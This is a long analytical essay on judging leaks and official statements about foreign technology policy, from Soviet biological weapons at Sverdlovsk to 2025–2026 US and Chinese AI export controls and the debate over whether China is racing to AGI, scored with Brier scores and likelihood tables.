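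The US government publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980. The CIA brought in Meselson to help assess possible explanations, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, and he came to find the meat story plausible. He still found it plausible in 1988, when Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present clinical details and autopsy evidence.

This view had some basis, because anthrax from livestock was a known problem in the region and the base rate therefore favoured the official account. But the outbreak's location near a military biological plant should have counted heavily against that account. The doctors' presentation was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Soviet government decided what foreigners saw. Alibek writes that KGB officers in Sverdlovsk had posed as doctors and visited victims' families with false death certificates.

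The denials continued into the programme's last years. After a senior Soviet weapons scientist defected to Britain in 1989, American and British leaders repeatedly pressed President Gorbachev to close the programme. Leitenberg reports that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew about it while denying it. Soviet leaders also debated how to continue the cover-up, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

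In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, said in a newspaper interview that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He also admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. Like China's admissions of weakness in its 2017 AI plan, these statements went against the government's interest, which made them more credible than the earlier denials. After Vladimir Putin came to power, officials again claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive, so anyone who trusted the latest official statement would have changed their mind twice.

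Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and published its results in *Science* in 1994. The researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending from the plant. Livestock had died further along the same line. The strip's direction matched the wind on 2 April 1979, shortly before people fell ill. Inhaled spores can remain in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, so a single release could explain the late deaths. The wind records and the victims' daytime locations were more useful than the official medical evidence because the KGB had not prepared them for foreigners.

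### Made in China 2025 goes quiet

In May 2015 China's State Council issued Made in China 2025, a plan to strengthen ten industries, including robots, electric cars and chips. Its target was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and key materials by 2025. By 2018 the American government was citing the plan as a reason for tariffs on Chinese goods.

That June, China Digital Times, a US-based site that collects censorship orders, published leaked instructions telling Chinese media to stop using the plan's name. Reuters reported the same month that Chinese officials were playing down the plan with foreign diplomats. The name soon became rare in state media. In March 2019 the premier left it out of his annual work report, although it had appeared every year since 2015.

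Some foreign readers took the silence as a retreat, particularly after American newspapers reported in December 2018 that Beijing was preparing a replacement more open to foreign companies. Others suspected that only the publicity had changed. Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, publicly called the plan a waste of taxpayers' money in March 2019, which was one sign of real doubts inside China.

The government kept funding the plan's industries. In October 2019 it set up a second national chip fund with 204 billion yuan (about US$29 billion), compared with 139 billion for the first. A third fund followed in 2024 with 344 billion. By then, Chinese factories were making more than 70% of the world's electric cars, though the country still lagged in advanced chips.

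The leak accurately described what the media could print, but many readers used it to forecast state funding. A government would have stopped promoting the plan whether it had abandoned it or wanted to keep it without provoking Washington, so the silence was weak evidence of either.

The funding doesn't fully settle whether the plan survived. The first chip fund dates from 2014, before the plan existed, and American restrictions on Huawei in May 2019 gave Beijing a new reason to spend more on chips. The leadership might have spent some of the money even if it had dropped the plan, and its internal records remain secret.

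### Why famous mistakes are a poor sample

Historians write about these cases because someone made a serious mistake, so the cases cannot show how often analysts are wrong. Suppose analysts assess 200 foreign programmes and misread 50 of them. Historians later write about ten of the mistakes and two of the successes. The error rate in those 12 accounts is 83%, but the true rate is 25%.

Correct readings attract less attention because they often lead to no crisis. If every American official had agreed with Arrow in November 1962, the government would have needed no special panel, and historians would probably not have studied the cybernetics scare. Jack Matlock, the US ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, wrote in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that American intelligence on the Soviet Union was "right more often than not". Matlock was giving his impression rather than a count, but famous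 failures do not contradict it.

The cases also can't show whether analysts overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. Americans overestimated Soviet computing and the Fifth Generation, but an analyst who therefore discounted China's plans for electric cars in 2015 would have badly underestimated that industry.

Hindsight makes the right clues look more obvious than they were. The champagne factory now seems to prove that Soviet automation was mostly talk, but in 1962 an analyst could reasonably have thought that Moscow would concentrate its few good computers on one major project, as it had concentrated its rocket engineers. The Soviet Union had recently launched the first satellite and put the first person in space, despite its backward consumer industries.

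People also remember warnings as more certain than they were. Schlesinger wrote that the Soviet Union "may have" its new technology by 1970. Nobody can score this forecast fairly because he gave no probability. It was a good forecast if he meant a 20% chance and a bad one if he meant 80%.

The later evidence can be unreliable too. Wellerstein points out that historians of Soviet weapons have to work from intelligence reports, smuggled documents and interviews with people who may not be telling the truth. Leitenberg, speaking about his research in 2012, warned that only some of Alibek's claims were right. The account of the missing filter in Sverdlovsk is therefore less certain than the evidence for the wind's direction.

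A researcher estimating an error rate has to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. China's five-year plan for emerging industries, with its 69 major tasks, would be a good place to start. The researcher could collect what foreign analysts had written about each task by the end of 2017. As with the scorecard for leaks, someone who had not seen those forecasts could then judge what China had achieved by 2020. Foreign analysts probably ignored many of the tasks, and the researcher should count those too, because overlooking a task is also a forecasting failure.

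## Leaked AI rules in Beijing and Washington, scored against what followed

Forecasters can score some recent leaks about AI rules without an archive, because the governments involved acted publicly within months. In Beijing, two news reports in July 2026 came before a draft rule in October. In Washington, one report proved wrong within a week, and President Trump signed an order on state AI laws about three weeks after his staff had reportedly put it on hold.

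### What the July reports claimed

Reuters said in its story of 7 July that it was unclear "when or even if" limits would come. The talks also covered unreleased models, and two of the three sources said any limits might apply only to future models, according to The Straits Times. The one source who mentioned a possible national security offence also said officials might restrict who could fund AI start-ups.

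Some of this caution disappeared when others retold the story. The next day, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca 2026) called the subject of the talks "the government's proposal" and misnamed Z.ai as "X.ai". *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), a brief from the risk consultancy RANE, mentioned possible licensing requirements, which were not in the Reuters story. Licensing did appear in the October draft, but in July it was a guess. *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao 2026) said Beijing "appears to be edging toward" restrictions.

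Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026) summarises a 21 July Financial Times report that cited two people involved in the ministry's discussions with AI and chip companies. The ministry had asked about limiting foreign downloads of model weights, transfers of training data, and the production of Chinese-designed chips by foreign manufacturers. The measures could go into the next revision of the export catalogue, though regulators had not made a final decision.

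Reuters' summary left out one of the most accurate claims in the original, that China would still let overseas customers use the models and services. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a much shorter brief, included it.

The two leaks may have shared sources, since both named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). But the Financial Times had details about chips and the catalogue that Reuters lacked. The catalogue detail was especially useful because forecasters could check how far apart earlier drafts had come. The last three had come 53 and 24 months apart, so a new draft before the end of 2026 would have been slightly faster than usual. One did appear by then, after 21 months.

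### What was already public

A careful reader of public documents could have guessed part of the policy before either leak. The legal experts at the May roundtable had already proposed their tiered scheme for open-source AI, which included security reviews for more advanced tools. Washington's order on Anthropic's models came later, on 12 June, so the idea did not begin as a reply to it, though the order may have sped things up. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing had watched Washington control access to dangerous models and wanted "a similar function".

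On 17 July, between the two leaks, Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai that seemed to contradict them. He stressed the importance of encouraging open-source AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). A forecaster who ranked sources only by authority might have dismissed the leaks at that point.

The speech and the leaks were both good evidence, since the ministry proposed controls and made exceptions for open-source technology. Gradient Flow predicted something close to this in *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* while talks were still under way. It did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it advised readers to stop assuming that companies would openly release every future model.

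### The October draft, claim by claim

The commerce and science ministries' draft of 16 October would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, gives the thresholds for large models, citing Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft would restrict any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or is among the ten most capable in the world.

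The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would prohibit exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

The table compares the draft with the main claims in the two July reports.

| Claim in July | Source | Result by early December |
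|---|---|---|
| Limits on top models, both closed and open | Reuters, two people | Partly right: the draft covers transfers of the technology but exempts online use |
| Limits perhaps only on future models | Reuters, two people | Partly right: technology already public is exempt, but an existing closed model could be covered |
| Leaks and theft become a national security offence | Reuters, one person | Unresolved |
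| Limits on who can fund AI start-ups | Reuters, the same person | Unresolved |
| Controls go into the export catalogue | Financial Times | Right, in draft |
| Foreign customers keep using the models | Financial Times | Right for online services |
| Limits on foreign downloads of weights | Financial Times | Partly right: new releases may need a licence, but it could be automatic |
| Limits on sending training data abroad | Financial Times | Partly right: the draft sorts models by the data used to train them |
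| Limits on making Chinese-designed chips abroad | Financial Times | Partly right: the draft restricts some chip designs but may ease overseas production |

The claims with two sources did better than those with one, but the comparison is unfair. A government wouldn't use an export catalogue to create a security offence or regulate investors, so the October draft could hardly have confirmed the single-source claims, and they need their own tests and deadlines.

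Reuters also reported a motive, citing two sources who said Chinese officials feared that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against China. Claims about motives are usually hard to check, but this one fits the draft, which lists AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and malicious code generation, according to Yicai Global. That is only modest support, because a government could want to control hacking tools without having Mythos in mind.

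### How readers misread an official text

Even the published draft could be misread. The Associated Press story, Chan (2026), *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, correctly described it as a proposal, but Fortune ran the story under the headline *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). Anyone who saw only that headline would have thought the restrictions were already in force.

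ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft also raised concerns that Chinese companies would find it harder to take their models overseas. The thresholds alone could suggest the end of open Chinese models. Chan says two leading ones, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, have more than 2 trillion parameters.

But companies can still export restricted technology with a licence, and the ministry said open-source exports could qualify for automatic licensing. The draft also distinguishes between using a service and receiving the technology behind it. For example, a bank in Singapore could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website. If the bank wanted a closed model installed on its own servers, the developer might need a licence. If the developer had already published the weights, the bank could download them as before.

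The draft still matters. The ministry said the vast majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable, but that can be true even if the controls cover every model that foreigners most want. The top-ten test targets those models. Its result also depends on who ranks the models and when, so a company might not know in advance whether its next model will need a licence.

Chinese commentators mostly repeated the ministry's explanation. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says that regular updates to the catalogue help stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's best technologies. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, praises the draft for prohibiting core models while only restricting important ones. A state newspaper would probably have found experts to defend a stricter draft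 too, so their approval is weak evidence of how the ministry will apply this one. Zhao's account of the tiers is more useful, because readers can check it against the text.

The ministry described the revision as routine, but also as "necessary" to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A forecaster who noticed only "routine" would have underestimated how seriously officials took the AI entries.

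### What the companies did next

The registration requirement that came with the draft applied even to transfers already under way. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights".

If the announcement is right, the system was working within a week and officials were willing to let at least two well-known companies continue. But an account linked to the state broadcaster had reason to reassure foreign customers, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The account named two successful applicants but didn't say how many companies had applied or were still waiting. ChinaTechNews.com points out that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registration changed less than a headline about "approval" suggests.

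Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The release is strong evidence that the draft did not immediately end open releases of leading Chinese models. It is weaker evidence of what will happen once the rule is final, because Moonshot may have wanted to publish before then. A better test will be whether companies still release weights for models above the thresholds several months after the rule takes effect.

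On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. No final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December, about three weeks after public comment closed. Such a wait is normal for this catalogue, since the final version of the 2022 draft came almost 11 months after comments closed on 28 January 2023.

The ministry might also narrow the AI entries. In an earlier draft revision, described in Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022), it proposed limiting a restriction on AI interfaces, the technology that lets people talk to machines, to those for Chinese and minority languages. The existing entry covered speech recognition and similar tools in general. A forecaster should therefore give some probability to a final catalogue that keeps the AI section but covers fewer models.

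### Washington's H20 reversals

Analysts in Beijing face the same problem when they read the American press. On 9 April 2025 NPR, citing two unnamed people, reported that the Trump administration had dropped a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. It linked the decision to a dinner that Nvidia's chief executive had attended at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.

Six days later, Nvidia disclosed in a filing to investors that the government had told it on 9 April, the day of NPR's report, that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. On 14 April, officials told it the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

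The filing doesn't show whether NPR's sources described a real decision that officials quickly reversed or mistook a friendly conversation for a decision. But it was much better evidence of the policy than NPR's report, because Nvidia was describing an instruction it had received. A forecaster in Beijing who on 10 April gave an 80% chance of no new restriction by the end of the month would have a Brier score of 0.64.

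The policy changed again in mid-July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. The licence requirement stayed in place, but officials now intended to apply it differently. A Chinese analyst who tracked only published American rules would have seen no difference between May, when the rule blocked sales, and August, when officials were ready to approve them.

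### An order paused, then signed

On 19 November 2025 several American news outlets described a leaked, complete draft of an executive order. Under the draft, the Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and those states could lose some federal broadband money. Two days later Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had put the order on hold. Trump signed a revised version on 11 December.

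Both leaks could have been accurate, like the two January reports on H200 imports. The White House had drafted an order and then waited. Republican leaders in Congress were then trying to put limits on state AI laws into the annual defence bill, and Trump signed the order soon after they gave up. The final order kept the task force and the broadband threat. It also recommended that a federal law leave state child-safety rules alone.

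A pause usually affects when an order is signed more than whether it is signed. Suppose a forecaster in Beijing gave a 70% chance on 20 November that Trump would sign such an order by the end of the year, then cut it to 30% after the report of the pause. Because Trump did sign one by then, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. It was reasonable to lower the forecast somewhat, since only a few weeks of the year were left, but not to treat the pause as a cancellation.

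### Three weeks without Fable

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models shows how quickly Washington can change a policy already in effect. RANE dates the order to 12 June. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, lists an American ban on foreign use of two AI models in its 22 June issue and the withdrawal of the order on Anthropic's core models in its 6 July issue. The order therefore lasted at most 24 days.

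The second heading could easily mislead a reader in China. The Straits Times reported on 8 July that the government had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards, but that Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations. A Chinese company that correctly read that the order was gone, and planned to buy access to both, would still have been unable to buy access to Mythos.

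The issue of 22 June also shows how leaks can blend into official news. According to its contents page, the US Commerce Department was holding off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to its export blacklist. A reporter had asked about foreign press reports of this delay at a Chinese foreign ministry press conference on 17 June. The bulletin gives the claim the same kind of heading as the published order on AI models, so someone skimming the contents could not tell the press report from the official order.

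### A list that appeared for an hour

Official documents sometimes work like leaks. On 13 February 2026 the US government posted an updated list of companies it accused of helping China's military, then withdrew it about an hour later. According to Reuters' *US Withdraws List of Chinese Firms Linked to Military* (2026), the list added Alibaba and Baidu and removed two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC. Reuters interpreted the withdrawal as a sign that Washington wanted to protect its trade truce with Beijing.

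The withdrawn list was a good guide to part of what came later. The Pentagon's 8 June update added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a bulletin from a Japanese export-control centre. In February a forecaster could have inferred that officials had finished most of the work and that only the timing was in doubt.

CISTEC also describes China's reply. On 9 June the foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. On 22 June the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American companies. The same day, the finance ministry barred government buyers from purchasing products made by 46 American companies, including defence firms. In a record of how often the phrase precedes action, this would be one case, with a gap of 13 days. The case is uncertain because the ministries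 may have had other reasons for the measures.

### How Chinese experts read American rules

Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai examined an American chip measure that seemed to exempt smaller companies and research institutions. They warned that the exemption would probably be a licence exception with strict conditions. A buyer might have to prove where its money came from and that it was in business before October 2022.

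Foreigners who read "restricted" in the Chinese draft as "banned" were too pessimistic about access. The Fudan analysts warned Chinese buyers not to be too optimistic about the word "exempt" in an American text. In both cases, readers need to know what the licensing office will ask for, and leaked summaries seldom include that.

Cui Fan's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* sets out the events of autumn 2025 in order. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by blacklisted firms. China's commerce ministry announced new controls on 9 October. An American analyst who began with the October announcement would have seen an unprovoked Chinese escalation. Cui's chronology makes the Chinese controls look like a response, although officials may have had the texts ready, since ten days is a short time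 to prepare them.

### Which capital gives more warning

The table shows how long each early sign appeared before the official act it pointed to.

| Early sign | Official act | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters on model limits, 7 July 2026 | Draft catalogue, 16 October 2026 | 101 |
| Financial Times on the catalogue, 21 July 2026 | The same draft | 87 |
| Draft order on state AI laws, 19 November 2025 | Signed order, 11 December 2025 | 22 |
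| Withdrawn military list, 13 February 2026 | New list, 8 June 2026 | 115 |

The Chinese leaks gave more advance notice than the leaked American order, but much less detail. Readers learned in July roughly what Chinese officials were discussing, whereas in November they could examine almost every clause of the order.

China's procedure also gives foreign readers advance notice. The commerce ministry published a draft, asked for comments and will probably take months to finish. An American president can sign an executive order without publishing a draft, so a leak may be the only way for outsiders to see the text before it is signed. Leaks about published rules of these kinds are therefore more valuable in Washington, while leaks about unpublished instructions, such as those on Nvidia's chips, are more valuable in Beijing, because no draft will ever appear.

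### Which announced policies last

Recent American AI controls have often been short-lived, but several Chinese controls have not lasted long either.

| Measure | Announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US worldwide licensing system for AI chips | January 2025 | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| US licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Government promised licences in July 2025 |
| US 50% ownership rule | September 2025 | Suspended for a year from 10 November 2025 |
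| US order on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | Withdrawn by 6 July 2026 |
| China's tighter dual-use controls on exports to the US | December 2024 | Partly suspended from November 2025 |
| China's October 2025 export controls | October 2025 | Suspended for a year in November 2025 |
| China's last revision of the export catalogue | July 2025 | Still in force in December 2026 |

Chinese official texts recorded both American and Chinese suspensions. The spokesperson for China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) gave the dates of the American suspension in GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025). MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) suspended one paragraph of China's 2024 controls until 27 November 2026. A single trade truce produced all three suspensions in the table, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

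The American list also leaves out controls on advanced chips, the country's most durable AI policy. The newsletter AI Central dates the main controls to October 2022 and notes that the Biden administration tightened them every year. The Trump administration relaxed some of them in December 2025, but much of the system remains. Washington would have looked far steadier if the comparison had started with chips instead of recent reversals.

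A measure's purpose may be a better guide to how long it will last than which government issued it. Each government gave up controls aimed at the other when it wanted a trade deal. China's catalogue, which applies to exports to every country, has outlasted those controls. If that pattern holds, the AI entries in the October draft should last longer than a control aimed only at American buyers, but one catalogue is weak evidence for a general rule.

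### What four reports can prove

The score for each capital depends heavily on the deadline. Four leaks pointed to a policy: the two July reports on Chinese models, NPR's report on the H20 and the draft order on state laws. With a two-month deadline, both Beijing leaks fail and, of the two Washington leaks, only the draft order passes. With a six-month deadline, all four pass, because by then the ministry had published its draft and the US government had agreed to license the H20. NPR's report would then count as correct even though US policy contradicted it for the first three months.

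Even a record of four out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 100%. The two Chinese reports concern the same process in one ministry, so there are really only three cases. All of them became well known because a government later acted. The record is missing leaks about rules that officials quietly dropped, so it probably makes leaks look too reliable.

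## Is China racing to general AI? Where the evidence conflicts

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, before the United States does. They have read the same speeches, leaks and company accounts and reached opposite conclusions about what the leaders intend. Forecasters could check the July leaks about Chinese model exports against a draft rule in October, but no comparable text exists to settle this larger dispute.

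### A call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) has advised Congress on China since 2000. In November 2024 it urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. They wanted multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI supplies.

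In its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission described China's 2017 AI plan, large chip subsidies, military research and about 50 companies developing models. It also reported that Alibaba's chairman had said Chinese companies trailed American ones by at least two years, and it thought censorship might hold Chinese models back. The chapter is good evidence that Beijing wanted a strong AI industry, but it doesn't show that Beijing wanted AGI.

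The journalist Garrison Lovely raised this objection in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found technical mistakes, such as a sentence that called OpenAI a model and a definition of AGI that required systems both to equal people and to surpass the sharpest minds. He did not deny that China was racing.

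The technical mistakes matter little, because someone can confuse the names of chatbots and still be right about Beijing. The missing evidence matters more, and although the commission could reply that it received classified briefings and puts some findings in a classified annex, outsiders can't check whether the annex mentions AGI. Helberg's remark adds little by itself, since a commissioner who wanted America to race would probably have said the same thing even if the evidence were weak.

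The commission's later work describes China differently. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which the commission published in March, said that China had organised its AI effort around open models and rapid deployment, but called it "an open question" whether China did so by preference or out of necessity. The AI chapter in the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (USCC, 2026) is about China's bid to control the "AI stack", from chips to model weights.

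### One Chinese term with two meanings

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI in the American sense or "general-purpose AI". The Politburo used it in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate staged in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", presents both interpretations. The Believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, because everybody in the field was talking about it. The Skeptic answers that the People's Daily soon explained the term as AI that can do several tasks, as opposed to specialised AI.

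Officials' spending is a better guide to what they meant. The industry ministry listed "AGI" as a funding area, alongside the metaverse. The projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000, about 100 times as many.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also thinks official texts usually mean general-purpose AI. But his essay, copied on the website Personal Learnings, cites ChinaTalk on this point, so an analyst should not count the two as independent sources. Luong reached a similar view from separate research by CSET.

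"China" is ambiguous too. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai with jokes about the hype, and advises readers to decide who they mean by "China" before asking how seriously it takes AGI. A start-up founder's ambitions and the Politburo's priorities need separate forecasts.

### What the leadership has published

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. Officials spend months preparing these sessions, which usually publicize the leader's settled views rather than introduce new policy. According to an anonymous author in ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping's closing remarks stressed applications and self-reliance, without particular emphasis on AGI. But he also wanted national planning of computing resources and more data sharing, both of which a push for AGI would need. The author called the session "a continuation of ambiguity"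 on whether China was racing to AGI.

The State Council's AI Plus plan followed in August 2025. It set targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government, including a 70% adoption rate for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. According to Chan's essay, the plan does not directly mention AGI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, especially on chips. It also prioritises robots and other "embodied AI". Its instruction to coordinate the construction of computing infrastructure could sound like preparation for enormous training runs. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan, however, Beijing wanted to stop waste, because local governments had built data centres without checking whether anyone needed them.

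These texts are strong evidence that Beijing wants AI used widely, but weaker evidence that it doesn't want AGI. A government might keep an AGI project secret, as China did with its atomic bomb project in the early 1960s.

### What the leaks add

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. In March, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

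These reports suggest that Beijing values its AI experts, but it could do so for any of several reasons. The Journal reported that the advice also covered people in other sensitive industries, such as robotics. A government that only wanted better factories might still worry about losing its best engineers.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had secretly built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which makers of the most advanced chips need. Western controls prevent China from buying one. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites Chinese contacts who said a usable domestic machine was still roughly five years away. A machine ready in 2031 would not help China win a race that ends in 2028, though it could help in a longer one.

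If Chinese officials fear Anthropic's Mythos model, as reported, Beijing would have a reason to want an equally strong one, but also a reason to fix its software and keep its own hacking tools within China.

Graylin and colleagues also met leaders of Chinese AI laboratories that July. The leaders reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models, although officials were discussing limits, according to the leaks. Graylin suggested three explanations: the laboratories didn't know yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the limits were narrower than a general closure. The October draft, which allowed automatic licences for open-source exports, fits the third.

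### What the companies want and can afford

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal and gave a commercial reason. He said about half of global economic output goes to wages, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In January 2026 Z.ai co-hosted a Beijing summit called AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Senior people from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke there.

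Not every company shares this enthusiasm. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

Founders also benefit from talking about AGI because it attracts investors and ambitious researchers. Their statements are decent evidence about their companies but weak evidence about the state. DeepSeek may be becoming an exception. Graylin and colleagues report that it is now partly state-owned and that its value depends partly on expected state support.

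Estimates of investment put the United States well ahead of China. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Another estimate put Chinese investment at $98 billion, which would cut the American lead from almost nine to one to about three and a half to one. In the same year, xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computing to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

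We can't tell from the gap what Beijing would do with more chips. ChinaTalk's Believer says China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among many small sites. Graylin and colleagues write that Chinese companies still train their best models mainly on foreign hardware, through partners abroad, so counting only the clusters inside China understates the effort.

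### Three readings and their best cases

**Racing** means that China's leadership puts reaching AGI ahead of its other aims for AI. Helberg's claim that China is racing towards AGI comes closest to this meaning. Talk of an "AI arms race" is not enough to show racing in this sense. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum uses that phrase in a clip in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), but he mentions neither AGI nor what China's leaders want. The most carefully researched case for racing concerns an unusual route to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a trial of embodied AI in Wuhan, based on Beijing scientists' 2021 proposal to reach AGI through systems that learn from their surroundings. On this view, small computing clusters are weak evidence against racing, and factory robots could be part of the race.

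The Wuhan argument's main weakness is that it fits almost any evidence. If both a giant cluster and a factory robot count as signs of racing, neither helps much in judging whether China is racing. The trial shows that some Chinese scientists want AGI and have official support, but it doesn't show that the Politburo has put their goal first.

In a November report, investigators for the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) called China's free distribution of models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Beijing could pursue that strategy without trying to build AGI.

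**Spreading** means the leadership wants AI throughout the economy and has no separate plan for AGI. Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal was "not to achieve AGI" but to improve many industries with AI. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but thought policymakers and the industry as a whole cared more about efficiency, adoption and robots. He called China's chip programme "Manhattan Project-like" and saw it as a response to American controls. The Wire China published a similar argument that China did not appear to be racing.

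Chan's argument is stronger on published priorities than on what China's leaders would do with more computing power. He lists scarce chips and capital among the reasons for their approach, and those shortages could ease.

**Hedging** means spreading AI now while paying for the chips, staff and laboratories that would make a later race possible. Graylin and colleagues come closest to this view when they describe AGI as one goal among several, and ChinaTalk's account of the study session is also compatible with it. Someone who holds this view can accept Chan's description of current policy and still expect that policy to change. But forecasters can use "hedging" to avoid being wrong, unless they say what would start the race and when.

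### How much each item should move a forecast

The table gives illustrative chances of seeing each item if a reading were true.

| Evidence | Racing | Spreading | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts stress applications and give AGI little or no place | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Secret work on an EUV machine | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Travel curbs on AI staff | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Worry about Mythos | 80% | 70% | 80% |
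| Heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba aim for AGI | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| No known state project to pool chips for one giant model | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| Beijing keeps most Nvidia H200s out of the mainland | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The three leaks and the company statements fit all three readings. Each is less than one and a half times as likely if China is racing to general AI as if it is spreading AI. The last row is more useful because a government racing to general AI would probably have let its laboratories import every H200 they could get. It isn't decisive, though, because spreading AI also takes chips, and Beijing let companies use some abroad.

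An analyst who started with equal probabilities for the three readings and used only the leaks and company statements would put racing at 46%. Using all seven rows would put racing at 7%, spreading at 42% and hedging at 51%. So two people can disagree sharply about China mainly because they read different kinds of sources.

The calculation treats the rows as independent, but the travel curbs, the secret chip work and the worry about Mythos could all stem from fear of American pressure. If the analyst keeps only the chip work from those three, the probability of racing falls to 5%, and spreading becomes more likely than hedging, at 50% to 45%. The analyst therefore can't use this evidence to distinguish spreading from hedging.

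Someone who thinks Beijing would hide a race should raise two of the racing figures, those for the official texts and the missing project, perhaps to 80% each. Using all seven rows, the probability of racing is then 29%. But a giant cluster would be harder to hide than a line in a plan, because it needs a lot of electricity and many thousands of chips.

### What would separate the readings

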